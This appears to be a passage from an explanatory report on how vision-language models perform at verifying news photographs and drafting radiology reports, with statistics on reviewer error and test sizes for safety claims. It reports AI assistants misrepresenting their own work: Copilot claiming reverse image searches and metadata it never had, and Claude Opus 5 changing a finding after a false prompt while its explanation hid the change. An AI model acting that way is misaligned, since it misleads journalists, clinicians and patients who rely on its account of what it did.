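OpenAI's objection is stronger. It said that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image files, so a model may have answered without receiving the picture. That would explain some strange answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro described an AI-generated image of a political rally in Wigan as the back of a bus, and ChatGPT described it as a car boot sale. These look like the mirages that Asadi and colleagues found when they sent no image. Such answers would still mislead users who paste links, but they are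 weak evidence of how well a model interprets photographs.

### Ten genuine photographs

*Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) describes a test in which the Tow Center gave seven models ten photographs by professional photojournalists and asked whether each was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. A fact-checker could have found the answers fairly quickly with a reverse image search, which looks for copies of a picture. Only 14 of the 280 queries produced the correct place, date and photographer.

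GPT-5, the newest model, answered just over a quarter of its queries correctly. If each model received the same number of queries, GPT-5 gave about 11 of the 14 correct answers and the other six models gave about three in total. Some of GPT-5's success came from occasional reverse image searches, according to the article.

The other models mostly turned the picture into a text description and searched for that, which discards most of what makes a photograph unique. One model mistook a kitchen damaged by an earthquake in Morocco for one damaged by shelling in Ukraine, since "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" describes both. Errors also spread from one answer to the next. Most models recognised the Vatican in a photograph of Pope Leo XIV from May 2025, the month of his election, but named one of his predecessors, usually Francis, and then gave the wrong date and photographer. The article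 suggests that the models may have misidentified him because there are far more pictures of earlier popes.

All ten photographs were authentic, but each model labeled at least one as AI-generated, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high mislabeled six. Sometimes a model labeled a screenshot of a photograph authentic and the downloaded file AI-generated, or the reverse. Some models also invented evidence. For a picture of an earthquake in Myanmar, Copilot claimed to have run three reverse image searches and read metadata that the file didn't have, and it attributed the picture to "John Smith" in Moscow.

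Since the test contained no fakes, a model that called everything real would have made no mistakes on that question. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), of the rating company NewsGuard, ran a test with the opposite weakness. They showed chatbots only fake videos, so a chatbot that called everything fake would have scored perfectly. The videos were made with OpenAI's video generator Sora, and the visible watermark had been removed. Grok failed to identify them as AI-generated 95 per cent of the time, ChatGPT 92.5 per cent and Gemini 78 per cent. Neither test can show whether a model distinguishes real pictures from fake ones, because that requires both kinds in the same test.

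Newer assistants still disagree. In September 2026, Grok repeatedly defended an altered photograph of a White House dinner as real, while ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it and Copilot said there was not enough evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). One photograph is not enough to rank the four, but Copilot's kind of answer is right when a model has only the image to go on.

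### Synthetic mismatches and real ones

Research benchmarks are much larger, but they measure different parts of the job. NewsCLIPpings consists of news captions, and software paired half of them with a similar picture from another event. VERITE contains real cases from fact-checkers. AVerImaTeC pairs real image-and-text claims with evidence from the web. M4FC collects real fact-checks across several languages and cultures.

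| Benchmark | What a high score would show |
|---|---|
| NewsCLIPpings | The model detects mismatches that software created |
| VERITE | The model detects mismatches that people really spread |
| AVerImaTeC | The model reaches the right verdict with evidence from the web |
| M4FC | The model can do several fact-checking tasks in more than one language |

The gap between the first two is large. In *TRUST-VL*, Yan, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 198,000 worked examples of fact-checking. Before answering, their system searches the web with the caption for related pictures, and with the picture for related text. The table gives accuracy on both tests, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

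| Model | NewsCLIPpings (%) | VERITE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRUST-VL | 90.35 | 73.75 |
| SNIFFER | 88.85 | 72.50 |
| o1 | 86.80 | 71.75 |
| GPT-4o | 86.51 | 67.50 |
| Qwen2-VL | 70.94 | 70.00 |

TRUST-VL's training included examples from NewsCLIPpings but none from VERITE, which could explain some of its 16.6-point drop. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o and o1, which Yan and colleagues didn't train, fell by 19.0 and 15.1 points. Mismatches that people create are probably harder to detect because people choose pictures that fit the story. TRUST-VL's lead on VERITE over SNIFFER, a specialised detector, is also only five of the test's 400 pairs.

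Training helped far more with faces. On a test of digitally altered faces, o1 scored 50.06 per cent, no better than guessing, while TRUST-VL scored 88.50. TRUST-VL's score was 72.79 without the component that extracts visual details relevant to the question. A general assistant's output is therefore weak evidence that a portrait is unedited, at least for models of that generation.

### Finding the date and place in old newspapers

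Reverse image search often finds nothing. In *NewsRECON*, Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues (2026) report that search engines returned no web pages for 172 of 624 images (28 per cent) from fact-checking articles. NewsRECON instead searches an archive of 88,859 New York Times and Guardian articles for ones about the same place or event as the picture. One model picks out articles whose content resembles the picture, and two others rerank them by place and by date. The three top-ranked articles then go to a VLM with the picture.

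On a test set of New York Times photographs, this raised the share of exactly correct locations from 32.5 to 35.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the best of the five VLMs tested. The model's share of exactly correct dates rose from 3.2 to 4.8 per cent. On the 172 images without search results, the combination beat the best existing method by more than 8 points on a combined score for date and location.

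That score is generous for news. If d is the distance in kilometres between the predicted and true locations, then

location score = max(0, 1 − d/1000)

A model that placed a photograph from Gaza City in Beirut, about 280 kilometres away, would score 0.72 for that answer, although an editor would consider it wrong.

Tonglet and colleagues examined 50 cases closely and found that the retrieved articles corrected five wrong locations but made six correct ones wrong. The result on the full test set is better evidence that the articles help on balance.

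The archive might also help with events newer than a model's training data. Tonglet and colleagues trained NewsRECON only on images from before 2022. Its combined score was still 41.4 on 75 images from 2022 and 2023, compared with 38.7 on all 624 images, because the archive contained articles from those years. Adding articles is much easier than retraining a model. But an archive contains nothing about an event in its first minutes, and this one covers only two newspapers.

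### When a picture makes the verdict worse

Some claims are made in text, and a picture serves only as evidence. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) tested whether such pictures help models check 2,442 claims from the American fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes. Each model received the relevant text and had to decide whether it supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient to judge it. The researchers then added a picture, either one used by fact-checkers or one retrieved by software.

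| Model | Text only (%) | With fact-checkers' picture (%) | With retrieved picture (%) | Best choice for each claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.2 | 63.5 | 63.0 | 68.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.7 | 62.0 | 59.6 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 50.9 | 50.6 | 49.0 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 49.6 | 46.2 | 41.2 | 59.0 |

Pictures lowered accuracy for all four models, and retrieved pictures lowered it more. The last column counts a claim as correct if any of the three versions gave the right verdict. This overstates what a real system could gain, because nobody knows in advance which version will be right, and three attempts would improve the score even if the pictures only changed verdicts at random.

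The researchers also examined 112 claims on which the picture changed whether GPT-4o was right. The picture corrected 51 verdicts and made 61 wrong. Two annotators judged 80 of the pictures unnecessary because they repeated the text or were irrelevant, such as a plain portrait of someone in the story. The 32 necessary ones included a still from The Simpsons, for a claim about what a character says in an episode. Necessary pictures were significantly more likely than unnecessary ones to have corrected the verdict.

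This suggests that a newsroom should decide what a picture could prove before giving it to a model as evidence, though the image should not be ignored when the photograph itself is in question. The researchers propose a similar approach, in which one VLM judges whether the picture is needed and another gives the verdict.

### Where a model fits into the workflow

Suppose a newsroom receives a photograph of cars piled up in a flooded street, captioned as Italy this week. The photograph is actually from Valencia, by Alberto Saiz of the Associated Press, and is dated 30 October 2024. The Tow Center used it in its test.

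An ordinary reverse image search should come first. It compares visual patterns instead of descriptions and finds news articles that carry the photograph with its credit. Any copy older than the supposed event disproves the caption. A VLM can read and translate the articles and list the earliest dates, but a person should open the links, because models have reported searches they never ran.

If the search finds nothing, the picture isn't necessarily fake. In the Tow Center's test, GPT-5 inferred from a failed search that a real photograph from Gaza was fake. Suppose 10 per cent of the pictures a newsroom receives are fake, and the search finds nothing for 90 per cent of the fakes and 28 per cent of the genuine ones. (The first two figures are invented, and the third is the rate from Tonglet and colleagues.) Among 1,000 pictures, 90 fakes and 252 genuine ones would have no match, so about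 three in four unmatched pictures would be genuine.

The next step is to look for provenance records, which are details attached to a file or hidden in it about how it was made or edited. They can settle a case quickly, as in Full Fact's *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI*, where a hidden watermark called SynthID showed that the image came from OpenAI's tools. But a watermark can also mislead. A genuine photograph of the American congressman Ro Khanna and his father carried an AI watermark because someone had digitally altered parts of it to protect the family's privacy, according to Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026). A missing record is even weaker evidence, since a screenshot doesn't carry over the original file's metadata. Dedicated software should read these records, and a VLM can then explain them.

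VLMs are most useful for geolocation, which means working out from a photograph's contents where it was taken. The investigative group Bellingcat found that several OpenAI models outperformed Google Lens at this. In the Tow Center's test, most models read out-of-focus signs in a photograph of a protest in Los Angeles. Perplexity correctly identified the flood in the Valencia photograph from a Spanish licence plate, the architecture and the brown water. Grok identified many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a shirt that read "Venice Beach" and placed the flood in Venice, Italy, an error that would confirm the false caption in this example.

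A model should supply clues that a person can check against maps and street-level pictures, and it should do so before it receives the caption. Its guesses about place, date and photographer shouldn't count as three separate confirmations, because the guesses about date and photographer often follow from the guess about place.

| Step | What a VLM can contribute | Error it can pass on |
|---|---|---|
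| Reverse image search | Translate and compare the pages found | An invented match, or "no match" taken as proof of a fake |
| Provenance records | Explain the record in plain language | A blurred face reported as a generated scene |
| Geolocation | List signs, plates, buildings and plants | One misleading clue that determines place and date |
| Comparison with the caption | List each claim and the evidence for it | Approval because the scene merely looks right |

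A credit from a reputable agency is strong evidence, as it was for the Gaza photographs, but agencies can also pass on errors. DW traced AI-manipulated pictures of Iran that reached the broadcaster RTL through the agency ANP, and the magazine Der Spiegel through dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago Images. All four suppliers got them from the French agency Abaca Press, which got them from an Iranian agency, SalamPix. A model that counted credits would have found four agencies vouching for the pictures, even though all four depended on the same source.

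## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

The best argument for using vision-language models in radiology now, despite their errors, is that they only write drafts. A radiologist corrects each draft and decides what goes in the final report. Even an imperfect draft may save typing or include a finding the radiologist would have overlooked.

Radiologists working alone make mistakes too. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, three specialists seriously disagreed with 13.9 per cent of the reports that other radiologists had written. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, describes a study from July 2026 in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. Waiting to deploy AI also carries risk. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency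 and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, mention a patient whom an emergency department sent home with a large pneumothorax because the first reading had missed it. The hospital called the patient back six hours later. A model running in the background had identified the case, but the researchers had not yet set up its alerts to reach staff.

### What the review has to achieve

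The argument depends on how well radiologists check the drafts. Let e be the share of drafts with a serious error, m the share of those errors that reviewers miss, and a the share of correct drafts to which reviewers add a serious error. The share of final reports with a serious error is then

remaining error = e × m + (1 − e) × a

Drafting is as safe as ordinary practice only if this is no higher than u, the share of reports in which the same radiologists make a serious error without a draft.

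*A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) provides realistic values for e and u. Its model, MAIRA-X, made a critical error in 4.7 per cent of its reports, compared with 3.0 per cent for radiologists. At these rates, 47 of every 1,000 drafts would be faulty, and radiologists working without drafts would produce 30 faulty reports. If reviewers miss 30 per cent of the faulty drafts and introduce an error into 0.5 per cent of the correct ones (both figures are invented), about 14 errors survive and reviewers add about 5, for a total of 19 faulty reports. If reviewers miss 70 per cent instead, the total is 38, which is more than radiologists would produce without drafts.

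Drafting is at least as safe as ordinary practice if the miss rate is no higher than [u − (1 − e) × a] / e. The table uses 0.5 per cent for a throughout, and its last three rows count serious disagreements in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* as errors.

| Model writing the drafts | Faulty drafts (%) | Faulty reports by radiologists (%) | Highest tolerable miss rate (%) |
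|---|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-X | 4.7 | 3.0 | 54 |
| MedGemma | 16.8 | 13.9 | 80 |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5 | 13.9 | 55 |
| Lingshu | 43.0 | 13.9 | 32 |

Another model in that comparison, AIRead, had serious disagreements in 5.3 per cent of its reports, so its drafts would have been better than the radiologists' reports even without correction. The result depends heavily on u, which was more than four times as high in one study as in the other. A hospital therefore has to measure u for its own radiologists, on the same films and with the same definition of an error.

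### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. It also affected people reading medical images with older software that marked suspicious spots. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) cite a study of such software in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*. In that study, the software raised sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that readers detect, by 1.6 points for the weakest readers but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six best.

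Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for suspicion of cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82.3 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. According to Diagnostic Imaging, nobody rated the mammograms without suggestions, so it's unclear how many of the wrong ratings the suggestions caused.

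AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes Pesapane's own experiment, published in 2026, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI ratings, and then with AI ratings and heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the model. The researchers had secretly shifted 30 per cent of the ratings by one category, which made them wrong but plausible. Readers followed a wrong rating in 36.1 per cent of cases when they saw it before deciding, and changed their answer to match it in 33.9 per cent when they saw it only afterwards. Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before they open the AI's, but these figures suggest that this gives little protection if they can still change their answers.

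With heatmaps, the two rates fell to 17.8 and 17.2 per cent. The heatmap session came last, though, so some of the improvement may be due to readers seeing each mammogram for the third time. Explanations helped much less in an earlier experiment by Jabbour's team. With deliberately biased AI, clinicians were 61.7 per cent accurate without explanations and 63.9 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

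A real product's errors can also mislead readers. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten British breast-screening readers interpret 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial tool. Working alone, the typical reader found 71 per cent (about ten) of the 14 cancers the tool had missed, but with the tool found 39 per cent (five to six). Having seen the mammograms before should, if anything, have helped the second time.

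The tool had also wrongly flagged 14 healthy cases. Readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of these with the tool and 21 per cent without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the researchers' conclusion that developers should concentrate on avoiding missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms. Whether readers do so probably depends on their experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers called a scan unremarkable 19 times out of 30 without a false alarm, but only 7 times out of 30 with one. Very experienced readers did so 19 times in both conditions.

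AI advice can still be worthwhile on average. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, readers' accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, the advice raises average accuracy if the AI is right more than 26 per cent of the time (4.8/(13.4 + 4.8)). For students, who gained 13.0 points when the AI was right and lost 9.6 when it was wrong, the threshold is 42 per cent. But the advice helps some patients and harms others, and if the AI errs mainly on unusual anatomy, most of the harm falls on patients with that anatomy.

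Reviewers who read a case correctly can still follow a wrong AI estimate when recommending what to do next. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw wrong AI estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4 per cent of the cases they had rated correctly, they changed the recommended next step to follow the AI.

### Studies of drafted reports

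In these experiments, the AI gave a rating, a mark or a risk estimate. A draft report contains many statements, and the reviewer has to check each one and notice what is missing.

Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) tested most directly whether reviewers catch errors, in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*. Three readers reported on 20 chest CT scans, starting either from a draft or from a standard template that describes a normal scan. GPT-4 had written the drafts from the original reports and planted one to three errors in half of them. The drafts cut the median reporting time from 573 to 435 seconds. There were about 8 clinically significant errors in the 30 final reports that started from drafts and 11 in the 29 that started from the template, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

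The paper doesn't report how many planted errors survived, so it can't be used to estimate m. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, which would make an invented nodule easier to notice but not a deleted one. Four of the seven authors worked part-time for a radiology AI company that one of them had co-founded.

Huang and colleagues studied ordinary clinical work on a much larger scale. Radiologists in a 12-hospital system used AI drafts for 11,980 X-rays, and the average time per report fell from 189 to 160 seconds. They still edited the drafts, and for the typical chest X-ray, the edits amounted to 31 per cent of the draft's word count. Colleagues rated 400 reports written with drafts and 400 written without, not knowing which were which, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists later added corrections or other notes to 17 of the reports with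 drafts and 16 of those without. This is good evidence against a large drop in quality. But Huang and colleagues didn't assign the drafts at random or plant any errors, and a rise in serious errors from 3 to 5 per cent could easily go undetected in samples of 400.

Other studies suggest that AI drafts can improve reports. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, two junior radiologists reported on each patient separately, one with a draft and one without. Reports written with drafts had an average quality score of 4.36, compared with 4.12 for those written without. A senior radiologist revised the reports before release, so the result doesn't show that juniors could safely use drafts without senior review. In another study, five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays, and drafts reduced their reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds,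 according to Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*. With drafts, they also detected 90.8 per cent of widened mediastinums, up from 84.3 per cent. That study's corresponding author worked for the model's developer, according to *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*.

Large time savings alone don't show whether radiologists spent less time typing or less time examining the images. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* reports that the median time for a normal chest X-ray fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds. That speed is plausible, since radiologists in another study averaged 14.8 seconds per film without AI. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) reports that drafts halved the time for a CT report to about 13 minutes, but acknowledges that accuracy and safety need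 a separate evaluation.

*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) gives a rough estimate of m. One radiologist checked 100 AI-written reports against the X-rays and found significant errors in 8. Two weeks later, with the model's written reasoning also available, the radiologist flagged the same 8 and 3 more. If all 11 were faulty, the first check missed at least 27 per cent of the faulty reports. The estimate is weak because it comes from one person, without an independent answer key, and a second look might have found more errors even without the reasoning. Reading the reasoning increased the median review time from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds, which could cancel out the time the draft saves.

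Written reasoning can also hide an error. After models had correctly answered a question about an image, Roy and colleagues gave them a false finding. Claude Opus 5 first described both halves of a patient's diaphragm as normally domed, but after a false statement attributed to a radiologist, it reported that the dome was lost. Its explanation cited details of the image and didn't mention that it had changed its answer.

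### Errors that sound normal

Reviewers are probably least likely to catch errors that match what they expect. An invented fracture would prompt a radiologist to take a second look. If the model defaults to the usual finding and describes two normal kidneys in a patient who has had one removed, the radiologist may not look again, because they also expect two kidneys and have read that sentence in thousands of correct reports.

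The average miss rate could hide this problem. Suppose 37 of the 47 faulty drafts in the earlier example contain a surprising error, which reviewers catch 90 per cent of the time, and the other 10 contain an expected error, which they catch 10 per cent of the time. Reviewers would miss about 13 errors, or 27 per cent, well below the 54 per cent limit for MAIRA-X. But 9 of those 13 would be expected errors, which affect the patients whose anatomy is unusual.

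Templates already posed this risk. The normal template in Acosta and colleagues' comparison group states that there is no pleural effusion before anyone has looked at the scan. But a draft may be more persuasive than a template, because the radiologist knows that a template isn't based on the patient's images.

The results of Taib and colleagues fit this explanation, since readers rejected some false alarms but missed cancers that the tool had left unmarked. However, two-thirds of the mammograms in that test showed cancer, so readers may not have expected a normal one. Neither that study nor those by Pesapane's team and Acosta and colleagues compared expected and unexpected errors that were equally visible and serious, so it remains an inference that reviewers miss more of the expected ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent text could worsen automation bias, and notes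 that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

These miss rates can't be applied to newsrooms, where checking the picture again often doesn't show whether an answer is correct. Full Fact and the Tow Center tested the assistants' answers but didn't study how journalists used them.

### A reader study that would test the safeguard

A convincing study would combine features that earlier studies had separately. Acosta and colleagues planted errors in drafts, and Huang and colleagues observed normal work. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays without AI and then saw AI results, 12 of which were deliberately wrong.

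The new study should use past scans with well-established findings, so that a planted error can't harm a patient. For each scan, a random selection of the radiologists should read it with a draft and the others without one, and every radiologist should read some scans each way. Most drafts should come unaltered from the product under test. The rest should contain planted conflicts, such as a note from the wrong patient or a flipped image.

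The researchers could test the effect of expectations by pairing errors about the same organ. One draft would report two normal kidneys on a scan that shows one, and another would report a missing kidney on a scan that shows two. Both errors are easy to see for anyone who looks, so if radiologists caught one much more often than the other, that would suggest expectations were the cause.

The workload should match a normal shift in length and interruptions, and planted errors should be rare. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that raising the share of cancers in a reading list may subconsciously change how readily radiologists flag an abnormality. Frequent errors in drafts could likewise make reviewers unusually alert. But keeping errors rare requires more reading. If 2 per cent of drafts contain a planted error, radiologists have to read 2,500 drafts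 to encounter 50 errors.

The results should give m separately for fabrications and omissions, along with the errors reviewers added, the errors they made without drafts, and the time they took. They should also show each radiologist's figures, because an average can hide losses among the best readers. It would have done so with the older detection software.

A newsroom could run a similar test with photographs of known origin and a mix of true and false captions. All the editors would have a deadline and their usual search tools, but only some would receive the assistant's assessment.

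## How many test cases a safety claim needs

A model that is right in 97.8 per cent of cases can still fail on two in five of the cases where its sources disagree. Suppose conflicts make up 0.5 per cent of a hospital's cases, and a model gets 40 per cent of the conflicts and 2 per cent of the other cases wrong. If w is the share of conflicts, then

overall error = w × e_conflict + (1 − w) × e_ordinary = 0.005 × 0.40 + 0.995 × 0.02 = 0.0219

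or about 2.2 per cent. If the model handled every conflict correctly, the figure would be 1.99 per cent, and if it failed on every one, 2.49 per cent. A test on 1,000 random cases couldn't tell these apart. It would contain about five conflicts, and its margin of error would be about 0.9 points either way. A buyer therefore needs a separate failure rate for conflicts, based on enough of them to mean something.

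### What a clean test proves

A model that gets through a test without a failure doesn't necessarily have a failure rate of zero. If its true rate is p and the n test cases are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same mathematics to tests for harmful chatbot responses and gives the sample sizes in the last two rows below.

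| Claim about the failure rate on conflicts | Clean conflict cases needed | Random images needed to find them, if 0.5% are conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 11,800 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 59,800 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 599,000 |

The limit means that a model with a failure rate of 1 per cent would pass the 299-case test only about one time in 20, not that the claim has a 95 per cent chance of being true.

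Good models often fail this test too. A model that fails on 0.5 per cent of conflicts, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of passing all 299 cases, and even at 0.1 per cent the chance is only 74 per cent. Testers can plan a larger test that allows a few failures. One failure in 473 cases, or two in 628, supports the same claim as none in 299. But they have to choose the size in advance, because if they start again after every failure, nearly any model will eventually pass. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses bounds that stay valid however often testers check the results, but these require a somewhat larger sample.

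More serious errors require stronger evidence. A model with a 0.5 per cent failure rate is only about 4.5 times as likely to pass 299 test cases without a failure as one with a 1 per cent rate. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds between the two rates and regards releasing the worse model as 100 times as bad as a needless delay. That regulator would need 915 cases without a failure, or 9,204 if the rates were 0.05 and 0.1 per cent.

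### Collecting conflicts on purpose

Few hospitals could have experts search 60,000 images to find 300 conflicts. It takes far less work to build a conflict set from corrected reports, misfiled notes and films with the wrong side marker, and then weight the results by how often such cases occur.

Suppose the hospital tests a model on 300 conflicts and 1,000 ordinary cases, and it fails on 120 of the conflicts and 20 of the ordinary cases. The pooled error rate is 140 out of 1,300, or 10.8 per cent, which is far too high an estimate of the overall error rate because conflicts are over-represented in the test. Putting the two failure rates into the weighted formula gives 2.19 per cent. The estimated failure rate on conflicts is 40 per cent, give or take 5.5 points. A random sample of 1,300 cases would include only six or seven conflicts, too few to estimate that rate precisely.

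The types of conflict within the conflict set also need weighting, because some are much easier to collect than others. Flipping an X-ray is easier than finding a patient with unusual anatomy. In this invented example, the 120 failures come from three types of conflict.

| Type of conflict | Test cases | Failures | Share of conflicts in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note from the wrong patient | 100 | 60 | 20% |
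| Flipped image | 150 | 30 | 30% |
| Unusual anatomy | 50 | 30 | 50% |

The weighted failure rate is 0.2 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 48 per cent, not 40, because the test contained too many flipped images.

The weights are uncertain too. If a hospital checks 2,000 random cases and finds 10 conflicts, the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.92 per cent, and ten are too few to estimate the mix of conflict types reliably.

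Researchers can save far more effort when they know the weights exactly. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on maths problems generated from templates. In one template, about 82 per cent of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. The researchers used an algorithm that learns which inputs tend to cause failures and samples more of them. They then weighted each result by the input's probability in the original distribution divided by its probability in the new one. In the best case, this needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for an equally precise estimate.

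That method would be hard to use in a hospital, because nobody knows the probability of each possible X-ray. Without those probabilities, a test set full of cases that the model gets wrong exaggerates its error rate. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance on radiology software from the US medical regulator, the FDA, accepts test sets enriched with abnormal or difficult cases, but recommends against choosing cases by how the software performed on them.

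### What weakens the bound

The 3/n rule assumes independent cases, but three scans of the same patient with one kidney are not three independent tests. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per patient and ρ measures how similar one patient's results are, from 0 to 1. With 300 scans from 100 patients and ρ at 0.5, the design effect is 2. The 300 scans then count as about 150 independent cases, and the upper limit doubles to about 2 per cent. Kaur notes that using this reduced number in the formula is only an approximation. The same problem arises when many of a newsroom's test photographs come from one flood.

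Sampling several responses to each prompt can also make a failure rate ambiguous. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that its model Claude 2 gave a harmful response to 4 of the prompts. Kaur points out that readers can calculate the failure rate per prompt but not per response, which is what matters to users. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran prompts 100 times at each setting, found that every model sometimes failed, and concluded that testing each prompt once underestimates the risk. Running each of many independent cases once gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate, but it can't show which cases the model would get wrong on another attempt.

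The bound applies only to cases like those in the test, which is a problem when the test uses edited images. If a model fails only on a kind of conflict that the test leaves out, it will show no failures in the test, whatever its failure rate in practice. A model may also respond to traces of editing that real conflicts don't have. GPT-4o scored 19 points higher on software-made mismatches between captions and photographs than on real ones. Testers should therefore include some real conflicts of every type and compare failure rates on real and edited cases before pooling the results.

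A model may also have seen the test items in training. The FDA recommends test cases that are independent of those used in development, but a hospital that rents a commercial model usually can't check whether its test cases are. The hospital's own unpublished films are less likely to have been in the training data than a public collection. For a newsroom, the best photographs are recent ones whose fact-checks are not yet online. A text-only baseline can expose some memorised questions, but not those the model answers by recognising the image.

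Wrong labels and automated graders can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. If a grader catches only a share s of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after n cases with no recorded failures becomes 3/(n × s). With a grader that catches 80 per cent of failures, 300 cases with none recorded support a limit of 1.25 per cent instead of 1 per cent. If the grader also marks 1 per cent of correct answers as failures, even a perfect model has only a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300 cases. If testers recheck the reported failures by hand but don't recheck a random sample of the passes, they will remove the false alarms and leave the missed failures.

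A perfect score can be a bad sign if the test labels are faulty. Raters judged 24 per cent of SegSub's labels for altered objects incorrect. If 300 cases had the same error rate, a model that matched every label would have given about 72 wrong answers.

The bound applies only to the version tested. The FDA may consider detection software modified if, for example, its developer changes the image processing, the training data or the parameters. With a VLM, a hospital should also rerun the test after changing the prompt or the order of the inputs, since either can change the answers. Testing many versions makes it more likely that one passes by luck. If a developer tests 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1 per cent, on independent sets of 299 cases, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes. A developer who reuses one set may also tune the model to it, so the final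 version needs a test on fresh cases.

### How many errors are acceptable

A raw count of errors gives a wrong adjective the same weight as an invented pneumothorax. Severity weights correct this. Suppose that in 1,000 reports, model A makes 40 minor and 5 dangerous errors, while model B makes 10 minor and 8 dangerous ones. B makes fewer than half as many errors. But if a dangerous error counts as much as 50 minor ones, A scores 290 and B 410, so A is safer. The models tie at a weight of 10. The weight is a judgement about harm, which clinicians should make before they see the results. A separate limit on dangerous errors is also sensible, because in a weighted total enough trivial improvements could offset an extra death.

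Fabrications and omissions need separate limits for a similar reason. A model can eliminate omissions by reporting every possible finding, or eliminate fabrications by reporting none. Diagnostic studies measure omissions with sensitivity and fabrications with specificity, the share of healthy cases that a test correctly identifies as healthy. *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort* describes the standard rule that each measure must exceed its own minimum.

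*Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) recommends setting those minimums by considering what happens to patients after a wrong result, then deciding how many missed cases and false alarms would be tolerable per 100 patients. Its example is a rule for deciding which children with a sore throat have a streptococcal infection and need antibiotics. About 35 in 100 have one. Experts wanted the rule to detect at least 80 to 90 per cent of infections and lead to no more than 40 prescriptions per 100 children. The paper sets the minimum sensitivity at 85 per cent, which means treating about 30 of the 35 infected children. That leaves at most 10 prescriptions for the 65 children without the infection, so specificity must also be at least about 85 per cent.

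The whole confidence interval has to lie above each minimum, not just the estimate. If the true sensitivity is 92 per cent, a study needs 179 infected children to show that it exceeds 85 per cent. If 35 per cent of patients are infected, the study has to recruit about 511 patients. A hospital could do the same calculation for each important finding in reports drafted by a VLM, with a higher minimum for pneumothorax than for an old healed fracture.

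### Testing against current practice

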